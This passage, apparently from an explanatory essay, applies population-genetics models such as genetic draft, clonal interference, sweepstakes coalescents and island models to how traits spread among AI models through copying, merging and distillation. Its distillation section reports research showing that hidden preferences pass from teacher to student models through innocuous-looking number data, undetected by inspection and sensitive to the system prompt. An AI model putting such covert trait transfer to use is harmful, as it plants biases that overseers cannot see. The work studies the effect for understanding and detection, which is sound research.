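3. The numbers follow a Poisson distribution, in which the variance equals the mean, so gains and losses balance when the mean is U/s.
4. In a Poisson distribution with that mean, a share exp(−U/s) of individuals has no harmful mutations.

Everyone outside that share has a permanent handicap, and their descendants eventually die out. The long-run ancestors therefore come from the mutation-free individuals, which gives

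Ne ≈ N exp(−U/s)

With N = 1,000,000, U = 0.1 and s = 0.02, the average individual carries five harmful mutations and only 0.67% carry none, so Ne is about 6,700. If each mutation instead halved its carrier's number of offspring, Ne would be about 819,000, because selection would remove carriers before many accumulated.

The formula assumes that harmful mutations never reverse, that each one cuts success by the same fraction, and that chance never eliminates the whole mutation-free group. With 200 fine-tuned variants and the same U and s, that group would average 1.3 members and soon disappear. The individuals with one mutation would then be the best available, until chance eliminated them too. This repeated, irreversible loss is called Muller's ratchet. *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence* compares it to model collapse, the deterioration of models trained on their own output.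 In its simulation, a population that adopted its own impoverished output as the new standard never recovered the items it had lost. Those losses came from random sampling, though, so the simulation does not test the formula.

### When improvements compete

Beneficial mutations can also interfere with one another. If two arise in different asexual individuals, no descendant can inherit both, and their families compete until one disappears. Philip Gerrish and Richard Lenski worked out the consequences of this *clonal interference* in 1998.

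Let U now be the average number of beneficial mutations per offspring, each with an advantage s. In a Moran population, NU of them arise per generation and a fraction of about s survive the risky first steps. A survivor then needs about ln(Ns)/s generations to become common. Multiplying gives the number of rivals that also survive in that time:

NUs × ln(Ns)/s = NU ln(Ns)

If this number is far below 1, improvements usually take over one after another, but if it is well above 1, most of the survivors lose to a rival. In Gerrish and Lenski's analysis, a given improvement is less likely to take over in a larger population, and the ones that do take over tend to be bigger improvements.

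A family can also gain a second improvement while it is still a minority. Desai and Fisher (2006), in *Beneficial mutation-selection balance and the effect of linkage on positive selection*, calculated how fast a population adapts when this happens all the time. If all improvements have the same advantage, the number that take over per generation is approximately

s [2 ln(Ns) − ln(s/U)] / [ln(s/U)]²

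N appears only inside a logarithm. The table uses s = 0.02 and one beneficial mutation per 100,000 offspring. For the smallest population, which has almost no interference, the rate is NUs.

| N | Surviving rivals while one improvement spreads | Generations per improvement |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.03 | 5,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 99 | 240 |
| 1,000,000,000 | 168,000 | 110 |

Going from a million individuals to a billion only about doubles the speed of adaptation. Raising the mutation rate also brings diminishing returns, and Desai and Fisher conclude that mutations that raise the mutation rate help less in larger asexual populations. A company that releases many trial variants into a market could also see diminishing returns if those variants compete and never combine.

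### When a neutral trait travels with a winner

When an improvement takes over, neutral and even harmful traits on the same genome spread with it, which biologists call hitchhiking. Its effect on a neutral trait is random, because it depends on which individual got the improvement. John Gillespie named this effect *genetic draft* in 2000, in a paper about drift in an infinite population. Neher (2013) distinguishes drift from draft by whether differences in offspring number are heritable.

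In a simplified version of Gillespie's model, each generation has a probability ρ of a takeover in which the descendants of one random individual replace a fraction y of the population. A neutral trait with share x belongs to the winner with probability x. The takeover adds ρy²x(1 − x) to the variance of the trait's share, on top of the x(1 − x)/N from ordinary drift, so

Ne = 1 / (1/N + ρy²)

In an asexual population, a complete takeover has y = 1. If one occurs every 50 generations, Ne is 48 for a population of 1,000 and 50 for a population of a million, and it can never exceed 50. Larger populations produce more beneficial mutations, so they may have more frequent takeovers, and diversity could fall as N grows. Gillespie proposed draft to explain why species with enormous populations are not correspondingly diverse.

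The formula treats each takeover as instantaneous and averages over the long periods between takeovers. If a fifth of the population has a bargaining habit, the habit's share may hardly change for 49 generations and then jump to 0% or 100%. A Wright–Fisher population of 50 would have the same variance per generation, but the share would change gradually.

Suppose that once in ten releases, the descendants of one strong coding model replace 60% of all fine-tuned variants. Ne is then 24 for a market of 200 variants and 28 for one of 10,000, so the extra 9,800 variants have almost no effect on whether a neutral habit in the weights spreads or disappears.

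Draft also changes what we can infer from a habit that has spread everywhere. In the earlier example, universal flattery among a thousand assistants was strong evidence that flattery gave an advantage, but only because it was spreading on its own. If it started in a model that won customers through its coding, its spread is almost no evidence about whether flattery itself is an advantage. Payen, Sunshine and colleagues (2016), in *High-Throughput Identification of Adaptive Mutations in Experimentally Evolved Yeast Populations*, give the same warning about mutations in evolved yeast. They measured the effects of deleting or amplifying almost every yeast gene, one at a time, and found that most of these changes were neutral or harmful.

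However, the association between coding and bargaining may not be an accident. If training a model to code well usually makes it a tougher negotiator too, selection for coding skill will predictably lead to tougher bargaining in every lineage. Comparing separately trained lineages could help to distinguish this effect from an accidental association.

### Interference in yeast

Laboratory populations of microbes show how often improvements interfere with one another. *Adaptation to High Ethanol Reveals Complex Evolutionary Pathways* sequenced DNA from six separate yeast populations at intervals and identified 1,637 mutations in total. Of these, 117 had disappeared by the final samples, and 101 fell by more than 10% after reaching their peak frequency. The study attributes this pattern to clonal interference, although drift could have removed some of the rarer mutations. Some mutations appeared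 in more than one vessel, which is better evidence of an advantage than becoming common in just one.

Sequencing a whole population misses lineages that never become common. Levy, Blundell and colleagues therefore built a system that tracks 500,000 yeast lineages at once. They report that most beneficial lineages never rose above extremely low frequencies. They also found that the advantages of beneficial mutations did not follow the exponential distribution that Gerrish and Lenski had used. The choice of distribution affects predictions of how large the winning improvements will be, but not whether clonal interference occurs.

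### Merging as a form of recombination

Inheritance in AI models doesn't have to be strictly asexual. Developers can merge two models by averaging their weights, which may combine improvements from rival variants in one descendant. Biologists call the corresponding benefit of sex the Fisher–Muller effect.

*The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence* tested it with three specialists trained from one small base model, one each for list puzzles, string puzzles and arithmetic. The merged model answered 65% of questions correctly, compared with 59% for the best specialist. With a larger base model, the figures were 87% and 81%. On deliberately harder tasks, simple averaging only matched the best specialist, at 41%. Keeping the specialists separate and sending each question to the right one scored 50%.

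A child normally inherits a gene either whole or not at all, but averaging dilutes a change in the weights. If only one of four parents has the change, the merged model gets a quarter of it. A merge might therefore weaken a bargaining habit without removing it.

Merging also fails when the parents have learned conflicting ways to answer the same kind of question, such as "yes/no" in one and "1/2" in the other, because the merged model has to be wrong by at least one parent's standard. In another experiment, three lineages learned six skills over six generations. Accuracy ended at 27% when lineages had to merge with one another in every generation, compared with 80% when they never merged and 66% when they merged with an ancestor from three generations earlier. Developers can test a merged model and discard it if it is worse, which prevented the large drop in accuracy here.

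Merges are rare on Hugging Face, so most variants still inherit their traits as a package. If merging became routine, traits could become less tightly linked, but averaging would not separate them as cleanly as recombination separates genes.

### Distillation and subliminal learning

*Distillation* means training a student model to imitate a teacher's outputs. It could pass on a coding skill without the rest of the teacher's weights, and so separate the skill from the bargaining habit. Experiments on *subliminal learning* show that the separation may be incomplete. van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, describe and repeat the original experiment by Alex Cloud and colleagues, which works as follows:

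1. Give a teacher model a preference, for example by telling it that it loves owls.
2. Have it continue sequences of random numbers.
3. Remove every answer that contains anything other than correctly formatted numbers.
4. Train a copy of the same original model on what remains.
5. Ask the student to name its favorite animal.

Students often pick up the teacher's preference. In one of the new tests, with Alibaba's Qwen2.5, students trained on numbers from a teacher that preferred Donald Trump gave his name in 78% of answers about politicians, compared with 0.06% for students of an ordinary teacher. Inspecting the numbers would probably not have revealed the preference. In a check on one of the animal preferences, a classifier scored 0.53 at telling the two teachers' sequences apart, when guessing would score 0.50. But Ministral showed almost no effect, and some Qwen students became less likely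 to name the animal their teacher preferred.

A model that inherits one preference can inherit related ones too. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) tested teachers with preferences for 30 colors and found that a student could also become more likely to name related colors. Testing only for the teacher's own preference can miss these effects.

Cloud and colleagues found that transfer between different base models mostly failed. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, examined what the teacher and student need to share for transfer to work. They used small models, mostly with 160 million weights, whose starting weights and order of training data were known. The table counts a run as a success if the student became more likely to name the animal than any control student trained on neutral numbers.

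| What teacher and student share | Successful runs | Median increase among successes, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| The same base model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Starting weights, but not data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Data order, but not starting weights | 16% | 1.9 |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 |

All these models have the same design. Transfer between two families with different designs succeeded in 14% of runs, with a median increase of 2.5 points. A shared base model is not necessary for transfer, but it makes transfer far stronger. One student that shared neither starting weights nor data order with its teacher still gained 61 points, so a small median doesn't rule out an occasional large transfer.

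Researchers also disagree about how general the effect is. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) attributes it to LoRA, a fine-tuning method that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original weights unchanged. In their experiments, the effect was strongest with an intermediate number of added weights and vanished when they trained all the original weights. However, Tang and colleagues did get transfer when they trained all the weights, which is evidence against the effect being purely a LoRA artifact.

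Nief and colleagues also found that the preference usually appears only if the student has the same system prompt as during training. In one test, a student named the wolf 50% of the time under the same prompt and 13% under an empty one, compared with 9% before training. A company that changed the system prompt could conclude that the trait was gone.

*Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (Vo, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) continued the experiment for ten generations. Each new student was a fresh copy of the same base model, trained only on its predecessor's numbers. The original teachers mentioned owls in every test answer, the first students in 56% of answers and the tenth generation in 21%. The unmodified base model never mentioned them. With an empty system prompt, the tenth-generation students never mentioned owls either, but their internal activity was still shifted toward the teachers'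 on every test question. The researchers chose two of the three chains because their teachers produced plenty of usable numbers, so the rates may not be typical.

This gradual loss comes from imperfect copying. It is not drift, because each chain has one model per generation and therefore only one possible parent. A trait passed on this way would eventually become rare unless selection favored it or someone reintroduced it, although the loss slowed in the later generations.

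### Data pollination

Models also learn from one another unintentionally, when their outputs spread through websites and the text collections that developers train on. Xie, Pei and colleagues (2026) call this spread "data pollination" in their paper *Data Pollination*. From theory and experiments with 320 language models, they conclude that a population of models can avoid the collapse that occurs when a single lineage trains repeatedly on its own output. Performance stayed stable or improved across a range of tests, and they identify diversity among the models as the main protection.

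This fits Hodel and West's finding that several models did better than one over ten rounds of such training. A plausible reason, given in *What happens when generative AI models train recursively on each others' outputs?*, is that models can learn from one another concepts that their own original data lacked.

Data pollination can separate a trait from its package if the trait is visible in text. Suppose transcripts of one model's negotiations appear online and four other developers train on them. The model's bargaining style could then spread to their four lineages without its coding skill or anything else in its weights. Hidden traits would probably spread less well, because subliminal learning is usually weak between different base models.

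Exchange also gives popular models a new way to spread their habits. If the best coding model produces most of the text online, its bargaining style will be overrepresented in everyone's training data. This is still draft, but the habit now spreads through text and can reach models outside the original lineage. Benchmark scores like those in the pollination experiments would not reveal this, because five models can all score well while bargaining alike.

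### Which formulas apply to AI models

The background selection formula is the least suitable. It applies only when mutations are frequent, small, random and impossible to undo, and when there has been time to reach a balance, which takes on the order of 1/s generations. With s = 0.02 and yearly releases, that is 50 years. Fine-tuners' changes tend to run in the same direction, and developers test for defects and can return to an earlier version. Multiplying the number of models by exp(−U/s) would therefore give a figure that looks precise but has no sound basis. The idea behind the formula still applies in a weaker form, since models that nobody will build on should not count as potential ancestors.

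Clonal interference requires less. If one in a hundred new variants has a 10% advantage, a market of 200 variants has about six surviving rivals for each spreading improvement (200 × 0.01 × ln(20)). Most good variants would lose to other good variants. The logarithmic formula for speed is much less reliable here, because it assumes a long series of small, equal improvements and because a company can copy a competitor's published method without taking its weights. Doubling the number of variants would probably still produce fewer than twice as many lasting improvements.

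Draft depends least on how the changes arise. It requires only that people copy whole models and that a few models win large shares for reasons unrelated to the trait in question. But ρ and y are hard to measure, because a few years of records may contain only two or three takeovers. Laufer and colleagues found that the ten largest families on Hugging Face grew along S-shaped curves, slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again. A trait under selection spreads this way, but so do many new products, and the curves can't show which trait attracted users.

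## When one base model leaves thousands of descendants

Genetic draft takes several releases, because a winning model spreads through descendants that inherit its advantage. A model can also gain a large share of the market in a single release, without any lasting advantage. Suppose a developer publishes a base model in the same month that its main rival changes its license, and half of all new variants come from it. Its descendants may then do no better than those of other models. Biologists call this pattern *sweepstakes reproduction*. *Coalescence 2.0* (Tellier and Lemaire, 2014) describes it in sardines, cod and oysters, which produce huge numbers of young that mostly die early. A parent whose brood happens to survive can supply a noticeable share of the next generation.

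The formulas for effective size still work for one such generation. Over many generations they can mislead, because the family tree has a different shape and selection has different effects.

### Two lines at a time, or many at once

In Kingman's coalescent, the standard family tree, lines of descent meet only in pairs. In a Wright–Fisher population of 1,000, the probability that two variants have the same parent is one in a thousand, and for three variants it is one in a million. Three-way meetings are therefore rare enough to ignore if the tree includes only a few lines.

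If one variant founds 60% of the next generation, each line has a 60% chance of leading back to it. Of ten lines, about six merge into one there in a single step, which leaves five. The chance that fewer than three meet is about 1%. A family tree with such events is called a *multiple-merger* genealogy. In the extreme case, one parent founds the whole generation and the tree is a star, with every line running straight to that parent.

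### The Eldon–Wakeley model

Eldon and Wakeley (2006), in *Coalescent Processes When the Distribution of Offspring Number Among Individuals Is Highly Skewed*, added occasional huge families to the Moran process. Each step works as follows:

1. Pick one of the N individuals at random as the parent.
2. Choose its family size, Y, which includes the parent itself. Usually Y is 2, as in the Moran process. With a small probability e, it is ψN, where ψ (psi) is a fixed fraction of the population.
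3. Remove Y − 1 of the other individuals at random.
4. Fill their places with copies of the parent.

When each individual has one parent, Hössjer's formula for this model gives the probability that two randomly chosen members come from the same parent in the last step. This probability is the average of Y(Y − 1), divided by N(N − 1). Ordinary steps contribute about 2/N² to it, and steps with huge families contribute about eψ².

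Suppose there are 1,000 variants, ψ is 0.6 and a huge family appears once in 100,000 steps, or once per hundred full turnovers of the market. The chance that two lines meet in a given step is then 2.0 in a million from ordinary replacement plus 3.6 in a million from huge families, so huge families account for most of the shared ancestry. Two lines meet after 179 turnovers on average, compared with 500 in the plain Moran process. With a million variants and a huge family still once per hundred turnovers, they meet after about 278 turnovers, compared with 500,000. Having a thousand times as many variants lengthens the wait by only about half, because the wait now depends mainly on how often huge families appear.

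If e shrinks faster than 1/N² as the population grows, the huge families stop mattering and the ancestry again follows Kingman's tree. Eldon and Wakeley found five possible limits for this simple model, and only one of them is the usual model of population genetics.

### A rate for every kind of merger

Real families come in many sizes, so a general formula has to allow for every value of ψ. Berestycki (2009), in *Recent progress in coalescent theory*, explains it with coin tosses:

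1. Wait for an event in which one parent founds a share p of the population.
2. For each of the b lines still in the tree, toss a coin that comes up heads with probability p.
3. Merge all the lines that come up heads.

The probability that a particular set of k lines comes up heads and the other b − k come up tails is p^k (1 − p)^(b−k). Adding this up over events of every size, weighted by how often each size occurs, gives the rate at which those k lines merge:

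λ(b, k) = ∫ p^(k−2) (1 − p)^(b−k) Λ(dp), for p from 0 to 1

λ(b, k) is the merger rate for one particular set of k lines when b lines remain. Λ(dp) is the rate of events with size close to p, multiplied by p². Since p² is the probability that such an event unites two given lines, Λ(dp) is the rate at which events of that size unite a given pair. The exponent of p is k − 2 rather than k because Λ already includes the factor p².

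The formula covers the earlier cases. If Λ has all its weight at p = 0, only pairs merge and the tree is Kingman's. If all the weight is at 1, the tree is a star. In the Eldon–Wakeley model, the huge families put weight at ψ. If two lines meet in a huge family with ψ = 0.6, any third line has a 60% chance of joining the same merger, which cannot happen in Kingman's tree.

The formula allows only one group of lines to merge at a time. If two base models each produce a large part of the same generation, two groups merge at once, which requires a more general formula.

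### How heavy is the tail?

It would be useful to know which kind of tree to expect from data on family sizes. Schweinsberg (2003), in *Coalescent processes obtained from supercritical Galton-Watson processes*, answered this for the following model:

1. Each of N parents produces a random number of young, with an average above 1.
2. The probability that a parent produces at least k young is about C/k^a when k is large. C is a constant, and a is the *tail exponent*. A smaller a means that very large families are more common.
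3. N of the young survive, chosen at random, and become the next generation.

If a is 2 or more, the result is Kingman's tree, and above 2 the time for two lines to meet is proportional to N. If a is between 1 and 2, many lines can merge at once and the time scale is N^(a−1) generations. At a = 1, the time scale is about log N generations. Below 1, huge families appear in almost every generation.

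Schweinsberg's lectures, *The genealogy of branching processes*, include a short argument for the middle case. Let m be the average number of offspring per parent, so that N parents produce about Nm in total. To produce a given share of the next generation, a parent needs a number of offspring proportional to Nm. The probability that a particular parent has this many is proportional to N^(−a). Across all N parents, the probability that at least one does is proportional to N^(1−a), so such a large family appears about once every N^(a−1) generations.

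The table applies this to a million individuals. Its second and fourth columns assume that a parent has at least k young with probability exactly 1/k^a.

| Tail exponent a | Parents per million with at least 1,000 young | Time scale for two lines to meet, in generations, up to a constant | How often one parent founds at least half of the next generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 0.03 | 1,000,000 | once in 2 billion generations |
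| 1.5 | 32 | 1,000 | once in 4,200 |
| 1.2 | 250 | 16 | once in 125 |
| 1 | 1,000 | 14 | once in about 14 |

The constants can matter. With the exact tail used in the table, two lines take about 1,800 generations to meet when a is 1.5 and about 100 when a is 1.2. The time scale of 16 for a = 1.2 is too low by a factor of six, but both figures are tiny compared with a million.

*Inference of Multiple Mergers while Dating a Pathogen Phylogeny* points out that the variance of offspring numbers is infinite when a is between 1 and 2. The variance in any real market is finite, but it may never stabilize. Each new largest family dominates the average, so an effective size based on v, the variance of copy numbers, keeps falling as more data are collected.

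These results are for large populations. They could apply to thousands of agents that copy one another's notes and, less precisely, to a few hundred fine-tuned variants. They have little meaning for five base models, where any model with three successors accounts for 60% of the next generation.

### The same Ne, but different winners

In 2011, Ricky Der, Charles Epstein and Joshua Plotkin compared what happens to a trait in populations with the same variance effective size but different distributions of family size. Some results, including the average rate at which variation disappears, are the same in all of them, but the probability that an advantageous trait takes over can differ by orders of magnitude. In a 2012 paper on the Eldon–Wakeley model, they found that huge families can greatly amplify selection compared with a Wright–Fisher population of the same effective size, sometimes so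 much that an advantageous trait is certain to take over.

Selection can work despite sweepstakes because huge families are rare and it has time to act between them. Suppose 357 of 10,000 variants have a habit that makes them 20% more likely to be copied. A sweepstake occurs once in ten releases, on average, and the descendants of one randomly chosen variant then replace 60% of the market. While carriers of the habit are rare, nearly all sweepstakes start from a variant without it and leave 40% of the carriers in place. Over ten ordinary releases, a 20% advantage multiplies the number of carriers by about 6.2. Losing a sweepstake reduces that to about 2.5 times the original number (6.2 × 0.4), so carriers typically become more numerous even when they lose every sweepstake.

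The habit has a more than 99% chance of taking over. The effective size of this market is 28, and 357 out of 10,000 is about one in 28, the same share as a single newcomer in a Wright–Fisher population of 28. With the same advantage, that newcomer takes over with probability 0.31. If the habit were neutral, the probability would be about one in 28 in both populations.

The threshold in this example is an advantage of about 9.6%, at which growth over ten releases just makes up for one lost sweepstake. A trait with a smaller advantage may die out even if it has many carriers. A trait with a larger advantage would be certain to take over in an infinite market, where its share can shrink repeatedly without reaching zero. But in a market of only 200 variants, the same starting share is seven carriers, and two lost sweepstakes in quick succession would leave about one. Census size therefore matters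 a great deal here for an advantageous trait, even though it barely changes the drift of a neutral one.

If 5% of variants have a neutral habit, a sweepstake lowers its share to 2% with probability 0.95 and raises it to 62% with probability 0.05. The average stays at 5%, but someone watching one market will most likely see the habit decline and could easily conclude that customers dislike it. Okada and Hallatschek (2021), in *Dynamic sampling bias and overdispersion induced by skewed offspring distributions*, warn that standard models have difficulty with fluctuations from such "jackpot" events, and that a population expansion can amplify differences in family size. This amplification is a concern for any market growing as fast as the one for AI models.

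### Selection can produce the same tree

A multiple-merger tree can result from selection as well as luck. According to Tellier and Lemaire, Richard Neher and Oskar Hallatschek (2013), among others, found that rapid selection produces the kind of tree that Schweinsberg's model gives at a = 1, without any individual needing a huge family. A variant that leaves 1.3 copies per release, and passes that advantage on, has about 190 descendants after 20 releases. On a tree that shows only the last few common ancestors, this looks much like one parent with 190 children.

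At a = 1, Λ weights all values of p equally. When ten lines remain, 56% of mergers involve two lines, 19% involve three, and about 1% involve all ten.

Árnason and colleagues (2023), in *Sweepstakes reproductive success via pervasive and recurrent selective sweeps*, tried to separate luck from selection in Atlantic cod. Fewer cod survive to each successive age, but the survivors lay more eggs as they get older, and some females live for 25 years or more. An old female with an enormous number of offspring may have been lucky or unusually fit. The researchers counted how many mutations appeared in one of the sampled sequences, how many in two, and so on, and compared the counts with the predictions of random sweepstakes, in which luck determines who leaves many offspring. Rare mutations fitted a tail exponent of 1.35, while more common ones fitted progressively smaller exponents, down to 1.0.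 No single exponent fitted all the data, which is evidence against random sweepstakes with a fixed tail. The researchers favor repeated takeovers by beneficial mutations as the explanation.

Other processes can look like sweepstakes. Tellier and Lemaire note that strong recent growth also makes a tree more star-like. *Robust model selection between population growth and multiple merger coalescents* (2018) tests how to tell growth from multiple mergers and finds that leaving subgroups out of the model distorts the answer. *Multiple Merger Genealogies in Outbreaks of Mycobacterium tuberculosis* avoids some of these problems by using only closely related strains from one region, mostly from single outbreaks. Tuberculosis bacteria are a fairly good parallel for fine-tuned models because they almost never exchange genes.

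### Testing model families

Biologists usually have to infer family sizes from DNA. For open AI models, researchers can count many of the children directly. The quantity to fit is the number of offspring per release cycle:

1. Choose the length of a cycle and list every model that people could have copied during it, including those that nobody did.
2. Count each model's direct children from that cycle. Grandchildren belong to their own parents.
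3. Wait for a fixed period, such as six months, and drop the children that nobody has copied or run.
4. Choose a cutoff K and take the n models with at least K children each.
5. For each of these models, divide the number of children by K and take the natural logarithm. Add up the logarithms and divide n by the total. The result estimates a.
6. Repeat this with other cutoffs and other cycles.

Suppose K is 10 and five models pass the cutoff, with 12, 15, 20, 40 and 200 children. The logarithms add up to 5.66, so the estimate of a is 5/5.66, or 0.88. Dropping the model with 200 children raises the estimate to 1.5, so five large families are too few for a reliable estimate. The standard error is roughly a divided by the square root of the number of large families, so distinguishing 1.2 from 1.5 takes a couple of hundred of them, and probably several cycles of data.

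If half of all children lack a parent tag at random, every large family shrinks by about half and the exponent doesn't change. But missing tags are a problem if they are more common in some families than in others. Laufer and colleagues also found that Hugging Face records creation dates accurately only from March 2, 2022, and gives that date to all older models.

**Age.** All-time family sizes are much easier to obtain, but they can have a heavy tail even without sweepstakes reproduction. Suppose the number of new base models doubles every year, and every family doubles in size every 18 months. A family that is t years old then has 2^(t/1.5) members, and the share of families at least that old is 2^(−t), so the share of families with at least k members is 1/k^1.5. This is the tail in the second row of the table, but here every model reproduces at the same steady rate, and the biggest families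 are simply the oldest. In any six-month cycle, each family grows by 26%, or about one new child for every four existing models, and no model has an exceptionally large number of children.

**Preferential attachment.** People may choose models that others have already copied, because those models appear higher in search results or have better documentation. Suppose a third of fine-tuners pick a parent at random, and the rest choose in proportion to the number of children each model already has. In the long run, the share of models with at least k children again falls as 1/k^1.5. Which models end up with the most children is only partly luck, since models with an early start tend to stay ahead.

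Counting by cycle corrects for accumulated age but not for preferential attachment, because a popular old model will have many new children in every cycle. Comparing each model's count with what its earlier popularity would predict corrects for this. If the same model supplies 60% of new variants in five cycles running, that counts as one takeover rather than five. A neutral trait's share may have jumped in the first cycle, but it is unlikely to jump again while people keep copying the same parent. Real sweepstakes need new winners, with family sizes that past counts do not predict. A model can also have an exceptional cycle because it is in the steep middle part of the S-shaped growth that Laufer and colleagues observed, which is a reason to check the cycles before and after.

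The same records can help separate luck from inherited advantage. If a model left many descendants by luck, its children should have about as many children as other models released at the same time as them. If they have many more, the advantage is probably heritable, and the formula for draft is the better choice.

**Unused variants.** In Schweinsberg's model, a parent may have a million young, but only those that survive to join the next generation affect its ancestry. An automated pipeline that uploads 5,000 variants of one model overnight has likewise produced 5,000 young, but any that nobody copies or runs cannot pass on a trait or expose a user to it. Counting them would falsely indicate a jackpot. Compressed versions almost never have children of their own, but people may still run them, so they count as offspring when estimating how many users encounter a trait. Only the variants that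 people build on should count when predicting which traits future models will inherit.

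## Treating developers as separate groups that exchange models

The calculations so far have mostly let any new model descend from any old one. In practice, a developer usually builds its next model from one of its own and only occasionally takes one from a rival. Biologists call a subgroup within which most copying takes place a *deme*. Sewall Wright's *island model* is the simplest way to connect several of them. It has d demes of N individuals each, and fills every place in the next generation as follows:

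1. With probability 1 − m, copy a random member of the same deme.
2. With probability m, copy a random member of a common pool to which all demes contribute equally.

Here m is the *migration rate*. The clearest case of migration between AI developers is building on a rival's open weights. If 2 of a company's 40 new variants in a release cycle start from a rival's weights, m is 0.05 for any trait in the weights. Distilling a rival's model can also count, but only for the traits the student model picks up, so m may be high for coding skill and low for flattery.

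When a *deployer* (a business that offers an assistant to its own customers) switches from one developer's model to another's, no weights pass between the developers. The first developer's group shrinks and the second's grows. But the deployer probably takes its system prompts and stored notes along, so the switch is migration for traits contained in them.

When a developer adopts a rival's open model, the rival keeps it too. *Effective population size for culturally evolving traits* calls this *cultural exchange* and distinguishes it from migration, in which members leave for good. In the paper's simulations, two populations that swapped members through migration kept the same effective sizes at every migration rate, because each learner still chose among the same number of role models. Exchange raised the inbreeding effective size but not the variance effective size. For example, a developer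 that fills 40 places by choosing at random among 40 of its own models and 10 of a rival's has an inbreeding effective size of 50 and a variance effective size of 40. Migration and exchange both increased diversity, and very low rates were enough to produce most of the increase.

### How much variation lies between developers

*FST* is the share of a trait's variation that comes from differences between demes. Olsson, Laikre and colleagues (2017), in *gesp*, a description of a program for modelling subdivided populations, calculate it as

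FST = (hT − hS) / hT

where hT is the chance that two random members of the whole population differ in the trait, and hS is the chance for two members of the same deme. (They use the name GST for the version that covers traits with more than two variants.)

Suppose five developers have equal numbers of models, and 80%, 60%, 40%, 20% and 0% of their models flatter. Then hT is 0.48, hS averages 0.32 and FST is 0.33. If 40% of each developer's models flattered, FST would be 0. If all of two developers' models flattered and none of the other three developers' models did, FST would be 1.

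In the island model, drift makes each deme more uniform and migration mixes the demes. Trace two members of one deme backward. In each generation they have a chance of about 1/N of meeting in a common parent, and a chance of about 2m that one of them came from the pool. With many demes, FST is the probability that they meet before they separate:

FST = (1/N) / (1/N + 2m) = 1 / (1 + 2Nm)

### Five demes of 200,000

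Suppose each of the five base models belongs to a different company and has 200,000 assistants, each copied separately. The migration rate is 0.000001, so an average of one assistant per generation in the whole market has a parent from the pool. FST is then 1/1.4, or about 0.71.

Two lines of descent in different demes have a chance of 2m/d per generation of landing in the same one, so this takes 2.5 million generations on average. They need another million, on average, to meet in a common parent, including the time lost if they separate again. The sum is the effective size:

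Ne = dN + d/(2m) = dN / (1 − FST) = 3,500,000

This is three and a half times the census size. The formula is for many demes, and an exact calculation of the eigenvalue effective size for five gives 3.35 million. (Hössjer proves that the eigenvalue can be found by following pairs of individuals, which here requires only two cases: same deme or different demes.)

The effective size (Ne) exceeds the census size because in the island model every deme always supplies a fifth of the next generation. Drift can make all of one company's assistants alike, but that company's version can displace another's only through migration, which is rare. Without migration, each company would settle on its own version and the differences between companies would last forever, so Ne would be infinite.

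This result is badly misleading when applied to AI developers because it requires five companies to survive for millions of generations with equal influence on what comes after. It is also a long-run rate, and Olsson and colleagues warn that in many subdivided populations neither the one-generation effective size nor the long-term one is a complete description. Here, two assistants from one company initially become alike as fast as they would in an isolated population of 200,000, regardless of what happens over the next three million generations.

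### Companies that fail or dominate

Whitlock and Barton (1997), in *The effective size of a subdivided population*, dropped the guarantee. Their formula allows demes to differ in size, success and migration, and to die out and be founded again. If the demes have equal sizes and the same FST, it reduces to

Ne = dN / [(1 + V)(1 − FST)]

V is the variance of the demes' eventual contributions to the future population, scaled so that the average contribution is 1. When all contributions are equal, V is 0 and the formula gives the same result as the island model.

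Suppose five developers have 40 variants each and exchange models so often that FST is close to zero. If their eventual contributions are 3, 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0, V is 1.1 and the effective size is 200/2.1, or about 95. Whitlock and Barton conclude that subdivision usually lowers the effective size below that of a single mixed population with the same resources, which is the opposite of what the island model suggests.

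Failure can lower it much further. Barton (1993), in *The probability of fixation of a favoured allele in a subdivided population*, gives the effective size when each deme has a probability q per generation of dying out, and the descendants of one randomly chosen individual immediately refill it. With N copies in each of many demes, this is

Ne = d(1 + Nq + 2Nm) / [2(m + q)(1 + Nq)]

If q is 0.01 in the earlier example of five demes of 200,000 assistants, a given company closes on average once in a hundred releases, and a new one replaces it with assistants that all descend from a single model. The effective size given by the formula drops from 3.5 million to 250. The actual value is nearer 200, because with only five companies the founding model has to come from one of the four survivors. Having ten times as many assistants would make almost no difference, because when Nq is large and migration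 is rare, N cancels and the formula is close to d/(2q).

### One lineage per developer

Even that calculation treats the 200,000 assistants in a deme as separately copied. But a developer may choose one model per release and run every assistant on it. For a trait in the weights, that choice is then a single draw, so N in the formulas is 1 for each developer.

Two assistants from different developers share a parent one release back only if two things happen. At least one of the developers must have taken its new model from the pool, which has probability 1 − (1 − m)². The two choices must also coincide, which has probability 1/d. Therefore

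Ne = d / [1 − (1 − m)²]

With five developers and m = 0.1, Ne is 26. If every developer picks from the pool at every release, m is 1 and Ne is 5, as in a Wright–Fisher population of five. With three developers, Ne is 16 when m = 0.1 and 3 when m = 1.

In this model, Ne does not depend on the number of assistants. In the earlier model, with 200,000 separately copied assistants per deme and the same m of 0.1, Ne would be about a million. In both models, a tenth of all assistants get their weights from the pool in an average release, but here all of a company's assistants change over together.

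When a developer fails and its successor starts from a random model in the pool, the effect is the same as an adoption, so the probability of replacement can be added to m. If developers adopt a model from the pool in 10% of releases and are replaced in another 5%, m rises from 0.10 to 0.15 and Ne for five developers falls from 26 to 18.

### A useful trait's chances

Takeo Maruyama found in 1970 that dividing a population into groups (demes) does not change the probability that an advantageous trait takes over, provided that migration between them is symmetric. Barton calculated how closely this holds when demes are small. In demes of ten individuals, a trait with a 5% advantage that started in one individual had a 9.33% chance of taking over when each deme received one migrant every two generations, and a 9.31% chance when each received one every twenty.

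The random walk used earlier for the Moran process explains why. If copies replace members of their own deme, the number of carriers in any deme that contains both kinds is r times as likely to rise as to fall. Swapping members between demes changes neither the total number of carriers nor this ratio. Subdivision slows the walk because fewer demes contain both kinds, but it doesn't change the bias. A newcomer with a 10% advantage among five demes of 40 takes over with probability 0.091, the same as in a single pool of 200.

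Effective size is a poor guide to selection in a subdivided population. Barton points out that if no subpopulation dies out, effective size grows without limit as migration becomes rarer, but an advantageous trait's chance of spreading through the whole population stays the same.

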